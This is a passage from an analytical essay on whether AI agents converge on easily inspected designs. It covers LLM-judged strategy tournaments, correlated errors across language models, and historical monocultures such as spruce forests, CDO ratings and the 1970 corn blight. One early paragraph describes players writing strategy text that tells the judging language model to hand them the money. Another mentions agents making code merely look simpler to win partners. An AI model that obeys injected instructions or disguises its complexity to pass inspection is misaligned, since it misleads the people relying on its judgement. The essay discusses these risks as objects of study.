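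Glass's Open-Strategy Dictator Game avoids many of the problems of the 2013 tournament because a language model interprets the strategies, so players do not have to write software that analyses other software. The documents in an example tournament show what made a strategy easy or hard to judge.

The easiest document to understand was "tiger", which consists of the word "RAWR!" and a statement that it always keeps all 60 units. Another, "friend-to-all", contains the sentence "I always award the endowment equally." A reader can classify either at a glance, but neither gets a share from "hard-line", which gives nothing to selfish players or to players who are generous to selfish ones.

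Hard-line is much more difficult to judge. It shares only if sharing is a "necessary and sufficient condition" for the other player to share. To decide whether hard-line deserves half, a conditional cooperator has to predict what hard-line would do, which depends on the conditional cooperator's own decision. The language model worked through this circular dependence in several steps and concluded that hard-line would probably share, so it split the money equally.

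The conditional cooperator's wording helped hard-line by having the reader "treat plausible ambiguity" as a sign that the other player is a conditional cooperator. Giving unclear partners the benefit of the doubt removes much of the advantage of being clear. If the rule had been to refuse whenever there was doubt, hard-line could have lost half the money because of its complicated wording.

Reading strategies as ordinary text also creates a new way to mislead an inspector. A player could write a document that influences the language model directly, for example by telling it to give that player the money. One reader of the announcement predicted that the contest would become a competition to write such text. Manual review rejects clear attempts, but subtle wording could have a similar effect. Documents that language models usually read favourably would then spread, whether or not that reading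 was accurate.

### Convergence without any need for trust

Programs can also become alike when no one needs to trust them. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied Core War, a game in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. A warrior gains nothing by persuading an opponent that it is safe.

The researchers used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write and modify warriors. In each round, they searched for a new warrior that could do well against the champions of earlier rounds. They repeated the process 96 times, each time starting from a different human-written warrior. To measure behaviour, they recorded how every champion performed against 317 human-written warriors.

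Over successive rounds, the champions became better at surviving unfamiliar opponents, and champions from separate runs came to behave more alike. This convergence was weak, and full convergence would take an exponentially growing number of rounds on the curves Kumar and colleagues fitted. But it happened without any selection for legibility, so similar behaviour among AI agents would not show that inspectors had caused it.

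The source code's variation between runs stayed about the same, even as behaviour became more similar. This suggests that similarity in code is a more useful sign to look for. If agents spread because inspectors can reuse an audit of their code, the code should become more uniform along with the behaviour.

That test also has weaknesses. The researchers compared source code using a text embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a piece of text. The embedding may miss similarities that matter to an auditor. Each round began with the earlier champions from the same run, so part of the variation may reflect the different starting warriors. In a real market, developers could copy each other's code for convenience, which would make code uniform without any inspection.

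Kumar and colleagues also found that a simple formula could partly predict a warrior's success from its code. It accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in how many of the 317 opponents a warrior beat or tied. The search never rewarded warriors for being predictable, so some legibility can appear without selection for it.

### An experiment that would test the argument

None of these tournaments imposed a larger penalty on an inspector for reading a longer program, and none let players choose their partners. Most of the programs were a few hundred lines or less, and the populations were small. The 2013 tournament had 21 entries, and the evolutionary analysis by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had only three types of agent. The Coin Game records harm to the other player, but no tournament measured how programs treat anyone outside the game.

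A direct test could use pairs of programs that behave identically, one with 50 lines and the other with 500, where the extra lines never affect its decisions. If mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and inspection deducts 0.001 points per line from the inspector, reading the short version would deduct 0.05 points and reading the long one 0.5, so both would still be worth inspecting. Researchers could then compare four conditions, with programs that earn more points becoming more common.

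| Price of inspection | How partners meet | What the argument predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Inspectors choose | Neither version gains |
| 0.275 for every program | Inspectors choose | Neither version gains |
| 0.001 per line | At random | Neither version gains |
| 0.001 per line | Inspectors choose | The short version spreads |

If the short versions also spread in the first three conditions, something other than the resources used for inspection would be the cause. Language models might make fewer mistakes when they read or copy short programs. A fifth condition without inspection would show how much programs converge through competition alone, as in Core War.

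The next step would be to make some long programs more capable. If a long program brings its partner an extra 0.3 per deal, inspectors should still prefer the short one, because it saves them 0.45. If the long program brings an extra 0.6, they should prefer the long one. Varying this amount would show how much capability the population loses before inspectors switch to long programs. If they switch at an amount far from 0.45, that would suggest they also respond to something else, such as a general distrust of long code.

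To measure goodness, each deal could include a bystander who cannot inspect the programs or refuse to take part. Both partners could earn a little more by taking money from the bystander, and short and long programs should be equally likely to do so at the start. The Price equation then predicts that selection for short programs alone won't change how often bystanders lose money, although the extra income would favour programs that take from them. To separate these two effects, some runs could pay programs nothing extra for harming the bystander. In other runs, the short programs could start out better or worse behaved than the long ones.

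Length is only a rough measure of how hard a program is to verify. CupodBot is short but hard to prove things about, and an inspector can skip padding once it recognizes that the extra lines do nothing. A second version of the experiment could penalize inspectors for the computation they use to reach a given accuracy. Letting them share their findings would show whether the population then settles on a few designs, and giving some designs a hidden fault would show how many agents fail together.

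Such an experiment could be inexpensive. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner spent less than 50 dollars on access to language models for all their experiments, so researchers could afford many more runs. They would need the extra runs because luck alone separated three identical programs by four points in 2013. After the first results, researchers could let language models rewrite the programs between generations. Some agents might shorten their code to attract partners, while others might only make it look simpler.

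## Measurements of shared errors in deployed models

If each design of AI agent has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw, a population loses 1 per cent of its agents on average, whether it uses one design or is split equally between ten. Using ten designs cuts the chance of losing every agent at once from 1 per cent to 1 in 10²⁰. It also raises the chance of losing any agents from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent, but the loss is then usually a tenth of the population.

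Let q be the chance that a design is flawed and D the number of equally common designs. Let r be the correlation between the flaws of any two designs, which is 0 if the flaws are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The share of agents lost is q on average, whatever D and r are, and its variance is

q(1 − q)[1 + (D − 1)r]/D.

With q at 1 per cent, the variance is 0.0099 for one design and 0.00099 for ten independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between the ten, the variance would be 0.0054, more than half that of the single design. Using ten designs therefore protects a population much less if their makers tend to make the same mistakes.

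A single standard may also have fewer flaws than the designs it replaces, because more people check it. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a related point in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, that discrimination in hiring may be easier to detect and remove if every firm ranks applicants with the same algorithm than if the outcome depends on many algorithms.

Suppose heavy checking cuts the standard's flaw rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Its average loss is then a tenth of that of the ten designs, with about the same variance. Which population is safer depends on how harm grows with the share of agents that fail. If harm grows with the square of that share, the two are about equal. If it grows with the cube, the standard does about eight times as much harm on average, because its rare failure leaves no working agents to take over.

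### When a shared ranking makes everyone worse off

A shared algorithm can make decisions worse even if it never fails suddenly. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

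They prove that, for some level of the algorithm's accuracy, each firm does best to use it whatever the other does, yet both firms would make better hires on average if neither used it. The proof needs two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than the second choice.
- The firm that hires second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to have left a good candidate behind.

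The argument runs as follows:

1. If the algorithm were only as accurate as the evaluators, a firm whose rival used it would prefer its own evaluator. By the first condition, a fresh opinion is worth more than the algorithm's second choice.
2. Now make the algorithm more accurate until that firm is indifferent between the two. It then earns as much by following the algorithm as it would with its own evaluator against a rival that uses the algorithm.
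3. By the second condition, the firm would earn more still with its own evaluator if the rival also used one. Both firms would therefore be better off without the algorithm.
4. A slightly more accurate algorithm makes each firm strictly prefer it, and the loss remains.

The conditions hold in some standard models of ranking errors but not all. In one common model, sharing a ranking has no effect. The loss can also be small. In an example with three candidates, the hires were about 4 per cent worse than with separate evaluators.

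Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, firms acting in their own interest hire candidates whose total value is at least half what the best arrangement would give. The result holds if no candidate has a negative value and each source is at least as likely to rank any two candidates correctly as to reverse them. If sources can violate the second condition to any degree, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

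The harm in these models arises because each candidate can take only one job. A developer can copy an AI agent, so two clients can both hire the design that a shared audit ranks first. The harm would still occur with agents that have limited capacity, such as those that depend on scarce computing power or a single expert supervisor.

### How often different models give the same wrong answer

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Picking on the Same Person* that systems built from shared components tend to fail the same people. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea on a large scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used language models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one from Hugging Face and one from Stanford University (HELM). For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same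 wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both were wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected if models chose wrong answers at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs that agreed more often than chance | 100% | 97.5% |

Models from the same company agreed more, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Sharing a basic architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face, where architecture information was available. More accurate models also agreed more. On HELM, the researchers estimated that two models from different companies agreed on about 60 per cent of the questions both got wrong if both had average accuracy, and on about 74 per cent if each was one standard deviation more accurate.

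Some of the similarity had no obvious explanation. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a direct relationship between them.

These figures measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, not how often both fail. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than chance. The models tested are also well behind current ones. If errors continue to converge as accuracy rises, newer models may share even more of them, but the study could not test that.

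Kim and colleagues also used some models as judges, marking other models' answers correct when they matched the judge's own. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture, because they approved errors that they also made. Suppose an inspector and an agent are both wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If they give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases, the inspector approves errors in about 6 per cent of all cases, compared with about 3.3 per cent if they agreed in only a third.

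Inspectors that share errors may also reject the same good agents. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model rated highest. When 20 firms used different models, about 20 per cent of applicants still got no interviews. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. Some of the applicants who got no interviews were probably unsuitable. But if one inspector misreads a good AI agent, most other inspectors could misread it too.

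In a version where each firm hired one person, firms chose the best applicants when they used the latest model from each AI company. These models were more alike than a random selection, but their accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. Among the arrangements that used language models, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

### How many independent agents a group is worth

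A client might ask several agents for an opinion and go with the majority or the average. This works best if the agents make different mistakes. Suppose N agents have errors with the same variance v, and any two have correlation r. The variance of their average error is

v[1 + (N − 1)r]/N.

The average of M independent agents has a variance of v/M. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents that the group is worth:

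M = N/[1 + (N − 1)r].

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to four small language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers ran each model several times on questions about common misconceptions, each with a true and a false answer to choose from, and compared which questions each run got wrong.

| Pairs compared | Error correlation | Independent agents that ten are worth |
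|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the same model | 0.679 | 1.4 |
| Runs of different models | 0.396 | 2.2 |

For ten copies of the same model, M = 10/(1 + 9 × 0.679) = 1.41. Using a thousand copies instead would hardly help, because M can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.5 for copies of the same model and 2.5 for different models.

The researchers also let copies of one model trade on the answers in a simulated prediction market, where prices reflect what the traders believe. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 traders were about as accurate as a single agent. On some questions nearly every trader was right, and on others nearly every trader was wrong.

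Positive correlation also raises the chance that two agents fail together. If each fails with probability q and their failures have correlation r, both fail with probability q² + rq(1 − q). At a failure rate of 30 per cent, close to that of one agent in the study, two independent agents would both fail 9 per cent of the time. With the correlations in the table, this rises to about 17 per cent for different models and 23 per cent for copies.

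These numbers do not directly apply to the rare, fatal flaws in the opening example. Models that make the same mistakes about popular myths may not share a security flaw that appears in one deal in 10,000. Questions about misconceptions may also inflate the correlation, because different models learn the same myths from similar text. All four models are also far less capable than the best current ones.

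Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked each of three larger models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro) for the probability of a "yes" outcome on 568 already resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula above, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, slightly fewer than the 1.3 that Spiro gives.

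A large part of this correlation may come from the way he measured it. Spiro subtracted the same outcome from both models' forecasts, so an unexpected event pushes both errors in the same direction. Suppose two forecasters pick independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and half the questions resolve "yes". Each forecast has a variance of 1/12 and the outcome has a variance of 1/4, so the correlation between their errors is

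(1/4)/(1/12 + 1/4) = 0.75.

The comparison is not exact, because the language models forecast much better than random numbers would. But a correlation of 0.77 does not by itself mean that the models arrive at their forecasts in similar ways.

### Hard questions or similar models?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object more broadly in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that to claim models agree too much, a researcher must choose how much agreement to expect from independent models. Kim and colleagues compared wrong answers with random choices, which ignores differences in question difficulty.

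An example that is not from their paper shows how much difficulty can matter. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and every model has a 95 per cent chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 5 per cent chance for each hard one. Two models that answer each question independently are each right half the time overall. They are both right or both wrong on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent of questions, compared with 50 per cent if their successes were unrelated across the test, and their errors have a correlation of 0.81. This correlation arises only because the same questions are hard for both models.

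Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty with a method from educational testing called item response theory. The chance that model j gets item i right is

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how strongly success on it depends on ability. The function Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers estimated these quantities from the data and measured how much correlation remained. They used the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues and treated each possible answer as a separate item, so that the method could also detect agreement on particular wrong answers.

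The remaining correlation was much smaller than in the earlier studies, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement without assuming that the models influence or resemble one another. So before looking at the result, researchers have to decide which causes of agreement to discount.

The result also depends on which models the researchers include. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the models seemed to have almost no excess correlation, because the method treated any question that they usually got wrong as a hard question. The correlation appeared as the researchers added models from other companies, which got some of these questions right. The method can therefore make a population of models that are all alike look independent.

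The Hugging Face data still contain evidence of similarity after this adjustment. The models form two distinct groups that match their origins, such as contributor and model family. Differences in overall accuracy or subject strengths do not explain the groups well. For HELM, the researchers could not tell whether the models are independent or too alike for the method to detect their similarity.

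Comparisons on the same questions also avoid part of the problem. In the study by Begin and colleagues, hard questions would raise the correlation both between copies of one model and between different models, so they would not easily explain why it is 0.679 for copies and 0.396 for different models. This gap is better evidence of correlated failure from shared designs than either figure alone.

The distinction also matters for clients. If agents fail together because they share a design, clients can reduce the risk by using agents with different designs. If a deal is so difficult that every design fails at it, diversity won't help, and clients should look for a better agent or avoid the deal. The last step of the argument for selection concerns failures caused by a shared design.

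### How much the number of base models matters

Most customised agents are built on a base model that someone else trained. Two agents with different names and instructions may therefore have the same base model and share its errors. Spiro assumes, without measuring it, that people mostly consult three to five major models. None of the studies of model errors counted how many deployed agents run on each base model.

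Even without that count, the correlations measured by Begin and colleagues can give a rough idea of what difference it would make. Let H be the chance that two randomly chosen agents run on the same base model. To find H, square each model's share of the agents and add the results. The average correlation between two agents is then

0.679H + 0.396(1 − H),

and a very large group is worth about 1 divided by this number. The table applies the formula to hypothetical populations.

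| How agents divide between base models | H | Independent agents the group is worth |
|---|---|---|
| All on one model | 1 | 1.5 |
| 70% on one model and 10% on each of three others | 0.52 | 1.8 |
| Equally between two models | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Equally between four models | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| Equally between ten models | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Almost every agent on its own model | Near 0 | 2.5 |

The second row has four models but only about as much diversity as two equally common ones. Counting the available models can therefore overstate a population's diversity if most agents use the same one. The table also suggests diminishing returns, since going from one model to four equally common models adds about as much diversity as going from two to an unlimited number.

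These estimates cover only small models answering questions about misconceptions. If question difficulty causes most of the correlation between different models, better training might reduce that correlation more than adding designs would. For a security flaw that exists in only one base model, the share of agents using the most common base model matters more than the average correlation, because that share determines how many agents could fail at once.

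### Ways to reduce joint failure

A developer with only one set of training data may want to train several models that fail on different cases. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study when this is possible for models that give yes-or-no answers, such as whether to approve a loan. They want to limit the chance that all the models are wrong about the same person.

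If k programs learned from independent data and each was wrong about that person with probability q, all k would be wrong with probability qᵏ. Five programs with an error rate of 5 per cent would all fail about three times in ten million. If the programs share data, the probability that they all fail depends on why they fail.

Some errors come from random choices made during training, such as the program's starting values. Repeating the training with new random choices can then produce programs that fail on different people. Cohen and colleagues prove this for a training method that has a particular kind of stability. If the developer keeps the random choices the same but replaces the data with another sample, the answer about any given person must stay the same with probability at least 1 − ρ. If q is below one half, then with probability at least 1 − √ρ the data are such that the chance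 of all k programs failing on that person is at most

(2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

With q at 5 per cent, ρ at 1 per cent and five programs, this limit is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. It applies with probability at least 90 per cent over the choice of training data. Stability creates diversity by ensuring that errors depend on the random choices, which the developer can repeat, and not on the data.

Other errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose a small group of qualified applicants makes up a fraction p of the population and is missing by chance from the training data. Every program may then reject its members, however many times the developer repeats the training. With t/p training examples, the chance that the group is missing is about e⁻ᵗ. Reducing that chance to one in 1,000 requires a t of about 7, and reducing it to one in a million requires about 14. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst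 case, no training method can avoid needing more data in this way.

When data is plentiful, they recommend training programs on separate samples, which usually takes far less data than stable training. Neither method removes errors that come from a shared base model, a problem they leave for future work. Each separately trained program might also need its own audit, so the option of sharing audits would discourage owners from training programs separately.

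Owners may get some diversity more cheaply by giving copies of one model different instructions. Begin and colleagues asked ten copies to take different roles, such as a sceptic or a domain expert. The correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy, which made the ten copies worth about 2.1 independent agents instead of 1.6. Using different models gives only slightly more diversity than this. If an audit covered the base model under any instructions, owners could vary the instructions without paying for more audits. But different instructions would not remove a flaw in the model itself.

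Another option is to make the standard itself diverse. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a single system that combines the judgements of many algorithms can do at least as well as firms using those algorithms separately, although they are unsure whether it is practical. For AI agents, a shared standard might require several designs to approve a large payment. An auditor would have to check all the designs and the rule for combining their decisions, so the standard would be harder to verify than a single agent.

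### Why models make the same mistakes

The studies are relevant to the last step of the selection argument, that copies of a design fail together. They do not show that legibility caused agents to concentrate on a few designs. None measured how easy each model was to verify or whether clients chose it for that reason, and their results suggest other causes of similarity.

One possible cause of shared errors is training on similar text. Spiro found that, before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters had been too optimistic about roughly the same subjects as the language models. This suggests that the models learned some of their errors from people, but he compared only five subject areas and the result could be due to chance.

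Another cause of shared errors is training models to give answers that people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after one such method, direct preference optimisation. The correlation between the errors of separate runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. The training makes a model favour a narrower range of answers, so its copies make the same mistakes more often. Developers use this training to make models more helpful, and it would have the same effect even if nobody inspected the agents.

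Shared audits could still add to the concentration, but so could a model's ability, its price or its inclusion in software customers already use. To separate these causes, researchers would need to track each base model's share of deployed agents over time, along with its price, performance and ease of verification. If legibility matters, models that are easier to verify should gain more share in work where an agent could cheat its client, such as moving customer records, than in work where an exchange or a bank enforces the deal.

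## Historical cases of choosing what is easy to inspect

AI agents are too new for anyone to have watched a population of them settle on a few designs and then fail together. Forests, bonds, crops and office computers provide older examples, and people have had time to argue about why they failed.

| Case | Who inspected | What became easier to check | What many members shared | Main reason for uniformity |
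|---|---|---|---|---|
| German forests | State foresters | Volume of timber | Species and age | Timber revenue and ease of management |
| US mortgage securities | Rating agencies, for buyers | Credit risk, as a letter grade | Structure and rating assumptions | Demand for top ratings |
| US corn, 1970 | Seed companies | Very little | One inherited trait | Saving labour |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Auditors and regulators | Whether a firm monitors its computers | One security program | Uncertain |

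### Forests that foresters could count

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from state forests and feared a shortage of wood. As James Scott recounts in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), foresters had usually divided a forest into equal plots, one for each year a tree took to mature, and cut one plot each year. The most valuable trees were spread unevenly across the plots and the maps were poor, so income was hard to predict.

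Johann Gottlieb Beckmann devised a more exact method. His assistants walked side by side through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and marked every tree with the matching nail. They then subtracted the leftover nails of each colour from the number they started with to get the number of trees of each size. Mathematicians worked out how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained, and foresters used the results to estimate the timber and revenue of a whole forest.

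Foresters then changed the forests to suit the method. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. A chief forester could now track the forest's condition from tables in his office, and an inexperienced crew could manage it with a few rules. About three-quarters of the old forests had been broadleaf, but Norway spruce or Scots pine dominated the new ones.

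The first plantings produced more usable wood, matured sooner and reversed the decline in the domestic wood supply. Peasants lost the grazing, food, raw materials and medicines that the old forests had given them, but the foresters counted only timber in their tables.

The foresters' own losses began with the second planting. Scott quotes an estimate by the forester Richard Plochmann that production fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first generation had apparently grown so well partly because it used up nutrients the mixed forest had left in the soil. Trees of one species and age were also more likely to fall in the same storm or suffer from the same pests. Foresters put up nest boxes and brought in ant colonies to replace what the forest had lost, but they kept planting a single species.

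A crop could take 80 years to mature, so even an investor who foresaw the decline might have accepted it. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, money due in 80 years is worth about 9 per cent of that amount today. Losing a quarter of the second harvest would matter to the investor about as much as losing 2 per cent of an equally valuable first one. A design can therefore take over a population long before its weakness does enough harm for anyone to stop it.

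Ease of counting explains only part of this change. Foresters first planted Norway spruce to restore overused land, because it was hardy, grew fast and had valuable wood. They kept planting it because the first harvest was so profitable. Rows of oak would have been as easy to count, so the choice of spruce depended on profit. Scott writes that commercial and bureaucratic aims coincided, which makes it hard to say how uniform the forests would have become if counting had not mattered.

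Forest historians also dispute the background to Scott's account. The historian Jared Farmer, quoted in *Farmer reviews Radkau, "Wood: A History"* (Environment, Law, and History, 2013), dates the shift from woodland with many uses to guarded forests of tall timber to as early as the sixteenth century, some two hundred years before Beckmann's nails. According to Farmer, Joachim Radkau sees the feared wood famine as an institutional crisis, not an ecological one. Radkau's *Wood and Forestry in German History* (1996) also leaves open how closely foresters' practice matched their proposals. Grewe (2011) finds that foresters often managed to enforce the new system only after industrialisation had begun, so economic change may have mattered as much as new methods of measurement. Scott accepts that no forest fully matched the plan, since people nearby kept grazing animals and gathering firewood.

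Scott applies the word *Waldsterben* (forest death) to the worst spruce stands, which can mislead because much of the debate about *Waldsterben* among forest scientists concerned air pollution. Schäfer (2011) dates that debate to 1979–2007 in *„Lamettasyndrom“ und „Säuresteppe“*. *Deutsche Umweltgeschichte* lists several critical histories of it, including a chapter in a book about false environmental alarms. Plochmann's production figures are therefore better evidence for Scott's argument than the word.

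Spruce has also died on a large scale more recently. Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022) quotes a *Science* article by Gabriel Popkin, who visited a hillside in eastern Germany where brambles had replaced the tall spruces that stood there four years earlier. Popkin attributes the wider dieback to climate change. Uniform planting probably made it worse, because so many trees with the same needs faced the same conditions.

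### Securities built to earn a rating

A mortgage-backed security pays investors from the repayments on a pool of home loans. The bank that assembles the security divides it into slices called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, so the highest loses money only if many borrowers default. Before 2008, banks also pooled tranches from many of these securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which they divided into tranches again.

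To inspect a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) properly, a buyer would have had to examine a great many loans through two layers of contracts. Many buyers relied instead on a grade from a rating agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's, so the rating worked like a shared audit.

By December 2008, structured finance securities, which are made from pooled loans and other assets, accounted for over $11 trillion of outstanding US bond market debt. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, put this at 35 per cent of the market. More than half of the structured securities that Moody's rated had the top grade, AAA.

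Banks also designed securities with the rating in mind. In *The Alchemy of CDO Credit Ratings*, Benmelech and Dlugosz studied collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) backed by pools of corporate loans and found that the rules for what each pool could contain varied very little. They suspect that banks followed a standard model to get the highest rating at the lowest cost. Their data do not cover mortgages, but they point out that when CDOs have uniform structures, any error in the rating model affects all of them.

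The most damaging error in the mortgage models was underestimating how likely loans in different regions were to default together. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) explains that the models relied on good loans in one region to make up for losses in another. When house prices fell, borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country.

An invented example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a security pools 100 loans, each with a 10 per cent chance of default, and its top tranche loses money only if more than 20 of them default. If defaults are independent, this happens about once in 1,200 cases. Now suppose there is a one in ten chance of a national downturn, and each loan has a 37 per cent chance of default in a downturn and a 7 per cent chance otherwise. Each loan's overall chance of default is still 10 per cent (0.1 × 37 + 0.9 × 7), but the top tranche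 now loses money about one time in ten.

Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been AAA. On a single day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put under review more than 6,300 mortgage-backed securities and 1,900 CDOs, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). Although a downgrade is a change of opinion and not a default, the subcommittee found that the mass downgrades led holders to sell securities that no longer counted as investment grade, and helped collapse the market for them. A shared inspection can therefore add to a joint failure, because everyone who relied on it reacts at once when its result changes.

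Ease of inspection may be only part of the explanation. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also blames the agencies' drive for market share, pressure from investment banks, inaccurate models and a lack of staff and other resources. Federal rules allowed some institutions to buy only investment-grade securities, so those buyers needed a good rating whether or not they believed it. S&P disputed that its downgrades helped cause the crisis. In a statement quoted in HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*, it said that the downgrades reflected a fall in credit quality, and that it had failed, like many others, to foresee the speed and extent of the housing downturn.

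Some banks may also have chosen the rating agency most likely to approve their deals. In December 2005, S&P updated its criteria and put tranches from 18 deals under review. Benmelech reports in NBER's *The Credit Rating Crisis* that 14 of the 18 had ratings only from S&P, which suggests that their issuers had shopped for a favorable rating.

Lenders may also have changed their behaviour. Griffin and Tang cite research by Rajan, Seru and Vig on lenders' increasing reliance on hard information, such as credit scores, which is easy to record and pass on. This reliance can make the loans in a CDO look better than they are. It fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, in which people shift effort to whatever others can measure.

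This case is closer to the argument about AI agents than forestry is, because banks could redesign their securities in response to the inspection. Only the grade was easy to read; the securities themselves became no simpler. Banks that could obtain the grade cheaply sold more, whatever the quality of the underlying loans.

### A trait that saved labour

American corn was uniform in 1970 because a shared trait saved seed companies labor, and inspection had almost nothing to do with it. Seed companies produce hybrid corn by crossing two inbred lines, and workers had to remove the tassels, the male flowers, from one line to stop it from pollinating itself. A trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which plants inherit through the part of the cell outside the nucleus, made this work unnecessary. Seed companies used the trait for most corn by the 1960s, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's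 *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025). By 1970, an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of the crop carried it.

The trait also made corn unusually vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. Don Duvick, chief corn breeder at the seed company Pioneer, says in Heistad (1984), *Crop seeds, part 1*, that breeders had not known about this vulnerability. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, reports that the strain was discovered in the Philippines in 1961 and reached the Corn Belt in 1969.

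Farmers were growing many corn hybrids, which made the crop look more diverse than it was. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* recounts how the plant pathologist Art Hooker warned in the spring of 1970 that this variety concealed a weakness the hybrids shared. Customers who count AI agents by name could likewise overestimate their diversity if most of the agents run on one base model.

Bruns estimates that the epidemic destroyed 15 per cent of the crop and cost $1.0 billion. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) puts the loss at about 16 per cent, or $8 billion in current terms. Smith, Bubeck and Jones, all researchers at Pioneer, add in *Crop Genetic Vulnerability 35 Years after T-Cytoplasm* (2007) that some states lost half their corn, and that dry weather in the north and west prevented much heavier losses.

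The epidemic lasted only one year. North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* explains that growers could turn to seed without the trait. The hybrids from this seed resisted the disease, but they did not perform as well, and workers had to detassel the parent plants by hand again. Seed companies could change most of the corn crop within a season or two, while replacing a failing spruce forest could take 80 years.

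Better inspection might have made the crop more diverse. If seed companies had had a cheap test for resistance to the new strain, the most common seed would have failed it. Whether inspection increases or reduces uniformity depends on whether it tests for the common design's weakness.

### A security program on 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file for Falcon Sensor, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. The file made the program crash while Windows was starting, so the computers restarted repeatedly. The crash disrupted airlines, hospitals, payment systems and emergency phone services. The software engineer Laura Nolan (2024) notes in *Consequences of Compliance* that CrowdStrike apparently sent such files to every customer at once, and that customers had no control over the timing.

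Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected devices, fewer than 1 per cent of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*). Microsoft said the effects were so wide because many enterprises that run critical services use CrowdStrike, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*. If 1 per cent of machines had failed at random, a hospital with 1,000 computers would have lost about ten, but a hospital that ran Falcon on every computer could have lost nearly all of them.

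Nolan argues that compliance rules helped to concentrate the market. Organisations must satisfy many security requirements, and a ready-made product is an easy way to show an auditor that they have done so. They could instead divide their networks into separate zones or limit what each user can do, but demonstrating that such tailored measures are in place takes much more work. In her view, this gave CrowdStrike and a few competitors a captive market.

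This case illustrates the argument for selection, but the evidence for it is thin. Nolan's article is an opinion piece and contains no data on why customers chose CrowdStrike. Duggan, in *Teaching to the Test*, describes turning on irrelevant security settings many times just to pass an audit. His experience supports the claim that audits shape what organisations do, but not the claim that audits led them to choose CrowdStrike. Practitioners also disagree about how much easier CrowdStrike makes an audit. The common standards do not name a vendor, and some practitioners say an auditor takes the same steps whichever product a company uses. Others reply that companies choose products whose features match the auditor's checklist.

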